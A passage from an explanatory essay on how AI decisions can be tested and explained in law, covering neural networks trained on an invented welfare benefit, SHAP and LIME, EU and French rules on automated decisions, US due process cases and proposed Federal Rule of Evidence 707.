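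Changing the training data helped much more. When each ineligible claimant in the data failed only one condition, a network could no longer reject underage claimants for some other reason. Bench-Capon had found this too, though his retrained networks still approved women from 45 and men from 50. With 50,000 cases, the newer networks learned the correct thresholds of 60 for women and 65 for men.

In the top two rows of the table, the network with the higher ordinary test score (99.0% against 96.1%) is much worse at applying the actual rules, which should worry anyone who buys software based on its test score.

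Steging and colleagues also tried a version of the benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant facts. Networks learned both conditions almost perfectly, whichever kind of training data they had. Networks of this type can therefore learn such conditions, but the usual training data for the full version did very little to teach them.

### Looking inside the same networks

Bench-Capon also tried to find the rules by examining a network. Judging by its raw weights, a claimant's sex did not appear to matter more than some of the irrelevant facts. He then trained a network in reverse, to produce the facts from the decision. A fact whose value came out far from the neutral 0.5 presumably influenced the decision. Ten of the 12 relevant facts were among the 12 highest-ranked, but two irrelevant facts ranked above sex, and distance and type of patient were missing from the 12.

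This method could not have found the distance condition even in a perfect network, because distance matters only in combination with the type of patient. Some successful claimants live near the hospital and others live far away, so their average distance is near the middle of the range.

Explanation methods have improved since then. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME to the networks from the replication. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, anyone who knew the six conditions could see from the SHAP results that something was wrong. Sex and type of patient were not among the 20 most influential facts, and distance ranked no higher than the irrelevant facts.

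For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP gave high importance to distance and type of patient. This explanation looked sound, but the network scored only 64% on the distance set. It was using the right facts in the wrong way, which a ranking of facts by importance cannot show. Ten LIME explanations for each network did not contradict SHAP's, so an expert who relied on them would have judged this network sound.

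Symbolic methods also had trouble learning the rules for this benefit. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues review several programs that learned readable rules from the same data. One, called HeRo, reportedly produced very accurate rules that never mentioned contributions. Another struggled with distance, even after researchers removed the irrelevant facts and sorted ages into suitable bands.

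These failures show that a program that learns explicit rules can still learn the wrong ones. But a lawyer who knows that claimants must have paid contributions can read HeRo's rules and notice, without running any tests, that this condition is missing. Nobody could notice that by reading the weights of Bench-Capon's networks.

Readable rules are also easier to repair. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) describes a rule-learning program that accepts an expert's reasons for particular decisions. In one example, a bank gives credit to two blond customers and refuses a grey-haired one, so the rule "approve if blond" fits all three decisions. If an expert explains that the bank approved Mrs Brown because she is rich, the program must find a rule for her that mentions wealth. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* reports that, on the welfare data,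 the program learned very accurate rules after an expert had explained six misclassified cases. The only remaining fault was a slightly wrong distance threshold.

### From an invented benefit to real law

Steging and colleagues also used two articles of the Dutch civil code on when somebody must pay for damage. One requirement is that the unlawful act can be imputed to the person, either because it was his fault or because law or common opinion makes him answerable for its cause. Their version of the law uses ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. The person must pay in 112 of them.

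Networks trained on 5,000 cases saw nearly every possible combination and made almost no mistakes. The researchers point out that a lookup table would have done as well. Networks trained on only 500 cases, covering about a third of the combinations, still scored 98% to 99% on the ordinary test. They scored 91% to 94% on a test set dedicated to imputability, but a program that made everybody pay would have scored 87.5%, because 112 of the 128 people in that set have to pay.

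The networks' mistakes were concentrated in the other 16 cases, where nothing makes the person responsible. Steging and colleagues report an error rate of 87.5% in these cases for the three-layer networks, though their accuracy figures imply about 68%. At either rate, the networks got most of these cases wrong. A court that relied on one might order a man to pay for a shop window he broke because someone else pushed him through it.

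The ordinary test could hardly have revealed this. Half its cases came from the 912 combinations in which nobody has to pay, and only 16 of those combinations fail on imputability alone. Such cases would make up about 0.9% of the test, so a network could get every one wrong and still score over 99%. A training set of 500 would contain about four of them.

In 2023 Steging, Renooij and Verheij turned to the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* used a model of the article that legal experts had helped to build. The model turns 32 yes-or-no facts into five issues, and a violation requires all five. Networks were scored on a correlation scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Those trained on 5,000 generated cases scored 99.5 on the ordinary test and 93.1 on a test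 set dedicated to the issue they had learned worst. Training on cases that failed only one issue raised the second score to 98.3.

The flaw was much smaller this time. The researchers also flipped some of the facts in the training cases to imitate old decisions that no longer fit current law. Tailored training still improved the ordinary score when fewer than about 30% of the facts were wrong. But all the cases were artificial, because experts would have had to extract the 32 facts from real judgments by hand. Networks that read judgments directly might have quite different weaknesses.

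Researchers can also write dedicated tests for language models, which read prose. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) generated puzzles about witnesses from the kind of argument model that Dung published in 1995. Each puzzle tells the model to trust a witness unless somebody else testifies that the witness is a liar. In one, Alice reports that a train is late, Bob and Charlie both call her a liar, and Dan calls Charlie a liar. Dan's testimony discredits Charlie's, but nobody has contradicted Bob, so Alice should not be believed.

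OpenAI's GPT-4o concluded that the train was late. Its written reasoning mentioned Bob but then relied on Dan alone, so a careful reader could have found the mistake there. When the researchers reversed the order of the statements, the model solved the puzzle.

The pattern of errors over many puzzles was more informative. In a chain where each witness accuses only the one before, the solver should believe the first witness if the number of witnesses is odd and disbelieve the first if it is even. GPT-4o almost always solved puzzles with two witnesses but did badly on longer even chains because it tended to accept the first statement. A test with only odd chains would have hidden this tendency. OpenAI's o1-preview solved all 75 of the chains it was given and 91.6% of 262 branching puzzles on which GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed.

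These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform, but the method still works. Kordjamshidi and colleagues used the same basic idea in 2026. They changed the numbers in tax statutes, and GPT-5's direct answers got worse.

### What the testers knew beforehand

The welfare and tort experiments support DeVito and Jurs's complaint that a high success rate does not show that a system has sound grounds for its answers. They do not show that courts must exclude systems whose reasoning nobody can read. Bench-Capon found the missing conditions by testing a few dozen well-chosen cases, without interpreting the network's weights. A claimant's expert could do the same in an afternoon if the welfare office let her run its network.

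Bench-Capon stresses that only somebody who already knew the six conditions could have noticed that two were missing. To anyone else, the four conditions his networks had learned would have looked like the whole law. He concludes that altering the training data also required this knowledge, since nobody can build cases that fail exactly one condition without knowing what the conditions are.

Dedicated tests are of limited use for neural systems in court because they work best when someone can write down all the rules. A government that has all the rules could usually program them directly and get a trace as well. Face recognition has no such rules, so nobody can build a complete collection of dedicated test sets for it.

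Many legal questions can be only partly defined. Lawyers cannot define reasonable care completely, for example, but they agree that a driver's surname should make no difference and that driving faster through the same fog should never count in his favour. An expert could build a set of test cases for each of these points and use them on a network whose reasoning nobody can read. If the network failed a test, the driver's lawyer could show the court a specific error, although passing every test would not show that the network had learned the concept of reasonable care.

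### Whether people notice the mistakes

The researchers in these experiments were looking for a flaw and knew roughly where it might be. A juror who hears a program's result for the first time would find it much harder to spot a flaw, and showing her how the program works may not help.

In experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely.

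The researchers also included apartments whose prices the model got badly wrong, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula were worse at correcting these mistakes than people who could not. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded people who saw it and distracted them from how strange the apartment was.

Explanations did help the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment notice that the wolf classifier was relying on snow. But those students had studied machine learning, and snow is obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. A price formula based on bedrooms and bathrooms looks sensible, and its mistake becomes apparent only when somebody considers an unusual apartment. Robodebt's averaging was more like the price formula than the wolf classifier.

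This is a problem for the claim that traces help courts find mistakes, though a less serious one for lawyers than for jurors. The people in the price experiments had no stake in proving the model wrong and little time to study it. A defence lawyer has a reason to look for unusual cases like the apartment in those experiments, and she can hire an expert and point out the mistake to the jury.

People can also like an explanation without being able to use it. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues mention a study in which lawyers tried SHAP and LIME on a legal text classification task. The lawyers rated the two methods about equally and said they looked forward to more explainable systems. These responses do not show that either method would have helped them catch a wrong classification.

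People may also trust a machine for reasons unrelated to how it reasons. In *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom*, Beale and Lawrence describe an experiment in which people rode in a simulated self-driving car. Some people's car had a name, a gender and a human voice, and they trusted it more than people whose car drove identically but lacked these features. After an unavoidable crash caused by another simulated driver, they still trusted their car more and blamed it less.

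Beale and Lawrence also cite a review in which 24 of 29 studies favoured robots physically in the room over robots on a screen. They worry that designers could use such effects to make machine evidence more persuasive. If a friendly voice reads out a neural network's post-hoc explanation, jurors might trust it more than a printed trace, even if only the trace is faithful.

None of these experiments with people compared a symbolic trace with a neural network's output, and none asked mock jurors or judges to decide a case. A fair comparison would give three groups the same case and the same wrong result. One group would see the result with a trace, another would see it as a neural network's answer with no explanation, and the third would see that answer with a post-hoc explanation. Other groups would need to see a correct result in each form, because jurors who rejected everything a machine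 produced would catch every mistake but also reject correct results.

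## What the law requires to be explained when a decision is automated

People who lose a benefit or are refused a loan through an automated decision often see only the result, as many of Robodebt's targets did, unless a law requires someone to explain it.

The ordinary duty to give reasons does not favour any kind of program. Richmond and colleagues report that German, French, Danish and British law, like EU and European human rights law, requires officials to justify their decisions but not to give a full account of what caused them. An official who refuses a benefit because the claimant has too much capital can give that as her reason even if a neural network picked out the file. Newer rules on automated decisions require more, because they concern how the program reached its result.

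### Credit scores and EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human involvement, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also lets them ask the controller, the organisation responsible for processing their data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

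Credit agencies seemed to escape both articles, because an agency only calculates a score and a bank decides whether to lend. SCHUFA, a German agency, relied on this when a rejected loan applicant asked how it had calculated the score. It described its methods in general terms and withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). Without this ruling, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the bank usually does not know how the agency calculates its scores and the agency would have had no duty to explain them.

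France's Defender of Rights, in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), asks whether the same reasoning covers the risk scores that French family-benefit funds use to choose whom to investigate. The question also arises for the woman whose claim scored 0.90 for fraud. If officials investigate every claim that scores above 0.5, the network in effect decides who gets investigated, but a court would still have to find that an investigation affects her seriously enough.

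*SCHUFA* left open how much the controller has to explain. The Court of Justice considered that question in the case of CK, an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked about the check, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An explanation of that score is unlikely to explain accurately why she failed the check.

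An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what CK would need:

- the personal data that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the formula gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data got the same value.

The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's. With that list, CK could have checked the answers by recalculating her own score and seeing whether it fitted the others.

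In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list. It held that the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data the controller used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. The controller must meet it even if the system is complicated.

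A complete trace can therefore fail the test. The three steps of the time-limit example would pass, but the controller would have to write a faithful summary of a trace with several hundred steps. An interpretable model such as the New Mexico points table could pass almost unchanged.

A decision-maker that uses a neural network can probably comply too. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which a counterfactual explanation would do. But the Court did not say who chooses the counterfactual or how many the person should get, so the welfare office could tell the woman about her house move and leave out her cash wages.

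The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A controller who objects to disclosure must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case. A judge who receives a page of rules can compare it with the explanation the customer got, but if she receives a network's weights, she would need an expert to run the network first.

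### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR's right applies only when a computer made the decision essentially alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also applies when a person makes the final decision with a program's help. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including decisions on public benefits and credit. The organisation using the system must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

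Any of the three kinds of system could probably meet this duty. The welfare office might write that a network scored the claim 0.90, that an investigator reviews every claim scored above 0.5, and that the investigator found undeclared wages in the claimant's bank statements. This explanation covers the network's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the score was 0.90. Courts may eventually interpret "meaningful" as requiring more, since the Defender of Rights notes that the Act does not define the word.

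Two entries in Annex III concern courts. One covers systems that police or prosecutors use to evaluate how reliable evidence is. The other covers systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. A program that rates the credibility of witness statements would fall under the first entry if the police used it. DNA software is a less clear case, because it mainly produces evidence rather than evaluating evidence that somebody else has produced.

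The Act treats symbolic and neural systems alike once they are on the list. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added an annex with one code for symbolic AI and expert systems and five for machine learning, but these codes are used only to record which kinds of system an inspection body is qualified to assess.

However, some of the simplest rule-based programs may fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI requires that a system "infers" how to produce its output, and a recital excludes programs that only execute rules written entirely by people. The Nationality Act program, which reasons from encoded rules, would probably count as AI, but a program like Robodebt, which divided an annual income by 26, probably would not. Robodebt's victims would then have no right under Article 86, though they might still have one under the GDPR, which does not depend on whether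 a program counts as AI.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. For many systems that identify people's faces at a distance, the log must show:

- when each use started and ended;
- which database the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- who checked the result.

Such a log would have exposed the Woody Harrelson search, but the Act does not expressly require it to include the other candidates.

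Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That minimum may be too short for criminal cases. Francisco Arteaga spent nearly four years in jail before trial while he sought information about the face search, according to Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026). A European defendant in his position might get the right to see a log after the police had lawfully deleted it. An expert who wanted to repeat the search would also need the version of the network the police used, and the logging article does not expressly require anyone to keep old versions.

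Most of these duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus* postponed them in July 2026:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86, the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging and other duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Duties for other older high-risk systems | only after a significant change in design |

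People may be unable to rely on Article 86 from the first date. It gives rights against "high-risk" systems, but the article that makes the Annex III systems high-risk is among those postponed to December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. It could also argue that the Act does not apply to operators of older systems until somebody significantly changes the design. No court has settled either point, so somebody refused a loan in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

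### The French rule on self-learning algorithms

France has drawn a clearer line between kinds of system. In 2018 its parliament let public bodies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether statutes are constitutional. They argued that a self-learning algorithm can revise its own rules, so an agency using one would not know which rules it had applied.

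Under *Amendement n° CL237*, by the law's rapporteur, Forteza (2018), an agency must keep control of its algorithm so that it can explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it used the algorithm in their case. The Conseil constitutionnel inferred from this duty, in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

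This still allows some systems that learn from data. An agency could train a short list of rules on past cases, have its officials approve it, and use it unchanged. The agency is not allowed to use a neural network that keeps adjusting its weights after every new case with nobody checking the changes.

The law is hardest to apply to a neural network whose weights the agency has frozen. The prohibition may not cover such a network, because it does not revise itself, but the agency must still explain in detail how the network treated each person. The Conseil also upheld the law on the understanding that the agency defines the rules and criteria in advance. Officials can validate the network's results by testing it, but they cannot read and approve its rules. The agency might offer counterfactuals, as *Dun & Bradstreet* suggests, though "in detail" sounds more demanding than the "concise" explanation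 required there. A cautious agency would not let a neural network decide alone.

The Conseil was also stricter about secrecy than the Court of Justice was seven years later. If an agency cannot explain how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it must not let that algorithm decide alone. The vendor can keep its secret, but the agency then needs a different program or an official who really makes the decision. The law also bars fully automated decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. If somebody appeals a decision within the agency, the agency must reconsider it without relying only on the algorithm.

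French law requires explanations even when an official makes the final decision. The agency must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain how much and in what way the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where they came from, what parameters and any weights it applied to that person, and what operations it carried out.

A rule system can supply all of this from its trace, and a points table shows its weights. A neural network's weights are available too, but the Defender of Rights doubts that anyone can state exactly how much each fact counted. It quotes the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, who thinks explanation methods can only approximate this. SHAP and LIME can give different figures for the same fact, and the law does not specify which figure the agency should put in its letter.

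In 2021 Affelnet, the system that allocates places in French upper secondary schools, turned down every choice a girl had made. Her good grades made this surprising, so her parents asked to see the information behind the decision. Her points sheet showed 0.000 for school results, which her parents knew was wrong without having to understand the whole algorithm. The authority admitted the mistake and corrected it. A committee was supposed to assist with these decisions, but the Defender of Rights found no sign that it had looked at her case.

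Families and claimants cannot always get an explanation. An agency that refuses to explain its algorithm faces no penalty, although a court can cancel a decision that failed to mention the algorithm. France's commission on access to documents refused to release the variables and weights of the family-benefit fund's current fraud model, because fraudsters could use them to avoid checks, but it allowed the release of the variables in models no longer in use. The risk is greater with interpretable models, since claimants can use a points table to find mistakes but also to work out which answers to falsify.

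### Teachers in Italy and Texas

Italian judges developed similar duties from general principles of administrative law. In 2015 Italy's education ministry used a computer program to assign thousands of newly hired teachers to posts. Some had to move to distant provinces or teach at a level of school they had not chosen, and they complained that lower-ranked colleagues had received better posts. Nobody could tell them how the program had matched teachers to posts.

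In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in judgment 2270. It accepted the use of a program for such a large, repetitive task, but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. The ministry therefore had to show the teachers and the judges how the algorithm was designed, which data it used and what priorities it applied, and translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it. The court added that the program must contain a definite answer for every possible case, because a computer cannot exercise discretion.

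The same court was more permissive in judgment 8472, in December 2019. It accepted that algorithms could also help with discretionary decisions, but set three conditions. People must be able to learn that an algorithm is involved and understand its logic, a human must be able to check and overrule the result, and the algorithm must not discriminate. The court also refused to let suppliers rely on commercial secrecy, reasoning that a company that sells a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency this requires.

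A symbolic system suits these rulings well, because its programmers have already written the legal rule down in some form. An agency could explain a learned points table, but it would also have to give a legal reason for the points. A neural network would have the most trouble satisfying judgment 2270, because it contains no formula that anyone could translate into a rule. However, the ministry's program only applied rankings and preferences, so the court has not had to decide whether some other explanation of a network would be enough.

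American teachers had raised a similar complaint in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compared pupils' test results with the results predicted from earlier tests. A teacher could lose her job over a low rating. SAS kept the code secret even from the district, so neither the district nor the teachers could check a score.

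The district accepted that typing errors or faults in the code could make a score wrong. But it would not recalculate a single teacher's score on request, because that meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would have been expensive and might have changed everyone else's scores.

The US Constitution guarantees procedural due process, which means the government must follow a fair procedure before it deprives someone of life, liberty or property. The law treats some public jobs as property. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, but he did not order SAS to publish its code. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The French Conseil reached much the same compromise a year later, whereas the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had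 let judges keep using a secret score.

The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify. The ruling is therefore more a persuasive example than a binding rule. It also offers little guidance on neural networks, because EVAAS was a statistical model that people had designed. Publishing its equations would have made the model transparent, but each score depended on results from across the district, so a teacher would still have needed everyone else's data and an expert to check her own.

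### Does due process require a glass box?

Garrett, who joined Rudin in arguing for glass-box models in criminal cases, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process* that the Constitution already favours them. As Duke Law summarises the argument, a government that wants to take somebody's liberty or property must give her notice and a meaningful chance to respond. She can't respond to a calculation without knowing which factors it used and how much each one counted. A black box does not reveal this, so a government that relies on one gives her no real notice.

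The argument is strongest when the program's output is the whole case against someone. If Houston dismisses a teacher because she scored badly, she has nothing to answer except the score. The argument is weaker when officials use the program only to decide whom to investigate. If the welfare office uses a neural network to select a claim for review and then accuses the claimant of hiding wages shown in her bank statements, she knows what she has to answer. Garrett replies that investigations can themselves do harm, and gives Arteaga's long detention as an example.

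American courts also treat due process as a matter of degree. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision about disability benefits, they weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much it would burden the government. A readable risk score does well on this test because it makes errors easier to find and seems to be about as accurate as an opaque one. For face searches, no readable model of similar quality exists, so a court might well order the police to disclose the photograph, the candidates and the error rates instead of requiring a readable model.

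Garrett thus goes too far in saying that black-box AI cannot possibly be compatible with due process. A court could reasonably require a government to use a readable model if one works as well as the black box, and otherwise to base its decision on independent evidence.

### When opacity costs the manufacturer

The rules discussed so far require an organisation to explain a decision, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers a financial reason to be able to explain their products. It makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless, and it covers most commercial software, including AI. Each member state must write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

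Suppose a diabetic patient collapses because her insulin pump gave her six units of insulin. A neural network in the pump sets the dose from what she enters about her meals. The manufacturer says that she must have entered the wrong amount. Normally she would have to prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused her collapse, which is hard if nobody can explain how the network chose six units. The directive helps her in stages:

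1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as that is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets while doing so.
2. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the pump was defective.
3. If the manufacturer complies but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect, or its role in her collapse, is likely. The court must then presume whichever of these she could not prove.
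4. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

A recital gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. Under it, a claimant can show that proving her case is too difficult without explaining how the AI system works. She must still produce some evidence that a defect is likely, such as similar collapses among other users, so opacity alone does not make the manufacturer liable.

A manufacturer whose pump used rules could try to rebut the presumption with a trace. The trace might show that the patient entered 60 grams of carbohydrate and that the pump applied its rule of one unit for every ten grams. If she had eaten only 20 grams, the trace would show that the extra four units came from her entry. She could still argue that the pump should have flagged such an unusual entry.

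The manufacturer of a neural pump could do nearly as well with good records. If it had logged the patient's entry and kept the exact version of the network, an expert could enter 20 grams and see whether the dose fell to two units. If the dose stayed at six, the patient would have strong evidence of a defect. But if the manufacturer had not logged the entry, or had overwritten the network in an update, nobody could run this test and the presumption would be hard to rebut. Under another recital, courts should also presume a defect when a product lacks logging equipment required by law. The AI Act's logging duty starts in August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

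Rule-based software can be complex enough for the same presumption to apply. A patient with millions of lines of code and no trace might find a defect as hard to prove as in a neural network. Under the directive, manufacturers therefore benefit from being able to reconstruct what happened, whichever kind of program they use.

It would not help CK or the woman with the fraud score, because it covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal files, but not a refused contract or discrimination. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make other claims about harm from AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

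## Proposed standards for AI evidence

Europe's duties to explain automated decisions mainly protect the people affected by them. They do not govern when a judge should admit a program's output as evidence, and in US federal courts Rule 702 may not either if no expert presents the output. Suppose a police technician runs a photograph through a face-recognition network and testifies only that she ran the program and it returned the defendant's name. The prosecution might not need her testimony, because Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate a computer's output with a written certificate.

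Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. It comes from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges, lawyers and government representatives that began studying AI in 2023. The committee's chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, explained its reasoning to its parent body in the May 2026 *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The committee did not want to amend Rule 702 itself because it had changed that rule only three years earlier, and because a passage about machines would have been out of place in a rule for every kind of expert.

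### The first draft

The draft of Rule 707 published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert (National Law Review, *Decoding Proposed Rule 707*, 2025). If Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness, the judge could admit the output only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

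The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the rule could impose higher standards on geolocation data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, feared that the draft would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. That fear is understandable, since lawyers could learn from the rule how to get AI output admitted without an expert.

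### The redraft, clause by clause

Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, prepared three new versions of Rule 707, which differed mainly in when they required an expert. The first required an expert to show the judge that the output was reliable. The second ordinarily required one but allowed exceptions. The third also required an expert at trial, so that the opposing party could cross-examine someone, but Rule 707 would then have added almost nothing to Rule 702. In May 2026 the members preferred the second version.

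Clause (a) of that version repeats Rule 702's four conditions. It omits the phrase "more likely than not", which the committee added to Rule 702 in 2023, but the draft note, the official commentary that would accompany the rule, assumes the same standard. At the same meeting, the committee voted to seek comments on an amendment to Rule 104(a) that would make that standard the default for decisions on admissibility.

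As a compromise, clause (b) ordinarily requires the party offering the output to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge can accept other proof that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The note gives convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate as examples.

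Andrea Roth, who has advised the committee on the rule from the beginning, assumed that the word "provide" was chosen deliberately. If so, an expert might satisfy the judge with an affidavit before trial and never appear before the jury. The drafters recognised that this would leave the other side with nobody to cross-examine, but they offered only modest remedies. The opponent could call their own expert or show that the program had produced contradictory results, and the judge could warn jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable.

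Clause (c) requires reasonable notice, so the other side has a fair chance to respond. The first draft dealt with notice only in its commentary. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that she will need such evidence. The clause does not entitle anyone to the code, the training data or a chance to run the program. The note refers the parties to the existing rules of civil and criminal procedure for those.

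Clause (d) exempts facts that qualify for judicial notice, which are so well established that nobody has to prove them. Capra's example was a distance from Google Maps. In *Lizarraga-Tirado*, the appeal judges did something similar when they typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves. The Justice Department objected that judicial notice is too subjective to protect accepted technologies. Roth expected a period of uncertainty before courts agreed on which technologies qualify.

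The definition of AI in clause (e) comes from a 2020 statute. It covers machine-based systems that pursue goals set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this includes a thermostat. It also seems to include symbolic systems, because it does not require a program to learn from data. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, excludes programs that only execute rules written by people.

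By narrowing the rule to AI, the committee answered the complaint about surveillance footage but may have excluded ordinary accounting programs that badly need testing. Horizon, for example, added up deliveries and payments and did not predict or recommend anything. The earlier wording, "machine-generated evidence," would have described its balances quite well, although a court might still have decided that a witness could present the same sums without being an expert.

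### What the draft note asks of a judge

The note lists matters that a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether somebody else could reproduce or audit the output;
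- whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for example through research licences;
- whether the opponent has enough information about how and why the process works, including what a human expert would have had to disclose.

Advocates of measured accuracy would welcome much of this. The trial judge in *Gissantaner* asked the same question about similar circumstances. The note is weaker than Roth's proposal of a presumptive right to research licences. Under the note, access is only a factor for the judge to consider, so a judge could admit the output even if the vendor had refused to let anyone test it.

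The next passage deals with opacity. If nobody can explain the process, the judge "should in most cases" find that the party offering the output has not shown that the method is reliable. That party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the machine was trained and by establishing, for instance with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

This is much less strict than the three-tier scheme of DeVito and Jurs, but it still puts the owner of a neural network at a disadvantage. The November 2025 wording of the passage, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025), did not include the words "through an expert". With those words added, validation studies alone would sometimes be enough for a system that people can explain, but probably not for one they cannot.

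The drafters write that nobody can explain certain results "because the machine has developed the ability to program itself". Most neural networks that reach a court will have stopped learning long before, yet they are still opaque. A vendor might argue that the passage does not apply to its network because the network no longer learns. The better reading is that the passage applies whenever people cannot explain the process, whatever the cause.

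A more serious problem is that the note does not define "explanation". A vendor could attach a SHAP chart to every output and argue that this makes its network explicable. If the judge agrees, the vendor escapes the presumption against opaque systems, and the judge may look less closely at the network's error rate. SHAP charts can mislead, so for this purpose judges should count an explanation only if the vendor can show that it accurately reflects how the network produced the output.

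The note does not define a low error rate either. No single threshold would suit every use, but judges will need to ask which errors the vendor counted. A program that produces few false accusations may still wrongly clear many guilty people, so its record could support its use as evidence by the prosecution but give almost no support to its use by the defence.

### Two accounting tools in one fraud trial

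Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* gives the example of a fraud trial in which the defence offers an accounting report by an AI system trained on millions of financial records. To see how the redraft would treat different kinds of system, suppose prosecutors accuse a builder's bookkeeper of sending 62 payments to invented suppliers. Her lawyer wants to show that most of the payments were genuine, and can use either of two tools.

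The first tool is symbolic. It marks a payment as supported if it finds a purchase order, a delivery record and an invoice for the same amount, and if the supplier's bank account does not belong to an employee. It marks 58 of the 62 payments as supported and lists the documents for each.

The second is a neural network that gives every payment a probability of being fraudulent. It gives each of the same 58 payments a probability below 5%.

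Suppose the only witness is an office assistant who ran two tools: a symbolic one that compares invoices with purchase orders, and a neural one that estimates from patterns in millions of records whether a payment is fraudulent. Rule 707 applies only if a human witness would have needed to be an expert to give the same evidence. The symbolic tool's output might therefore fall outside the rule, because an ordinary witness can compare invoices with purchase orders. The neural tool's estimate looks much more like expert work.

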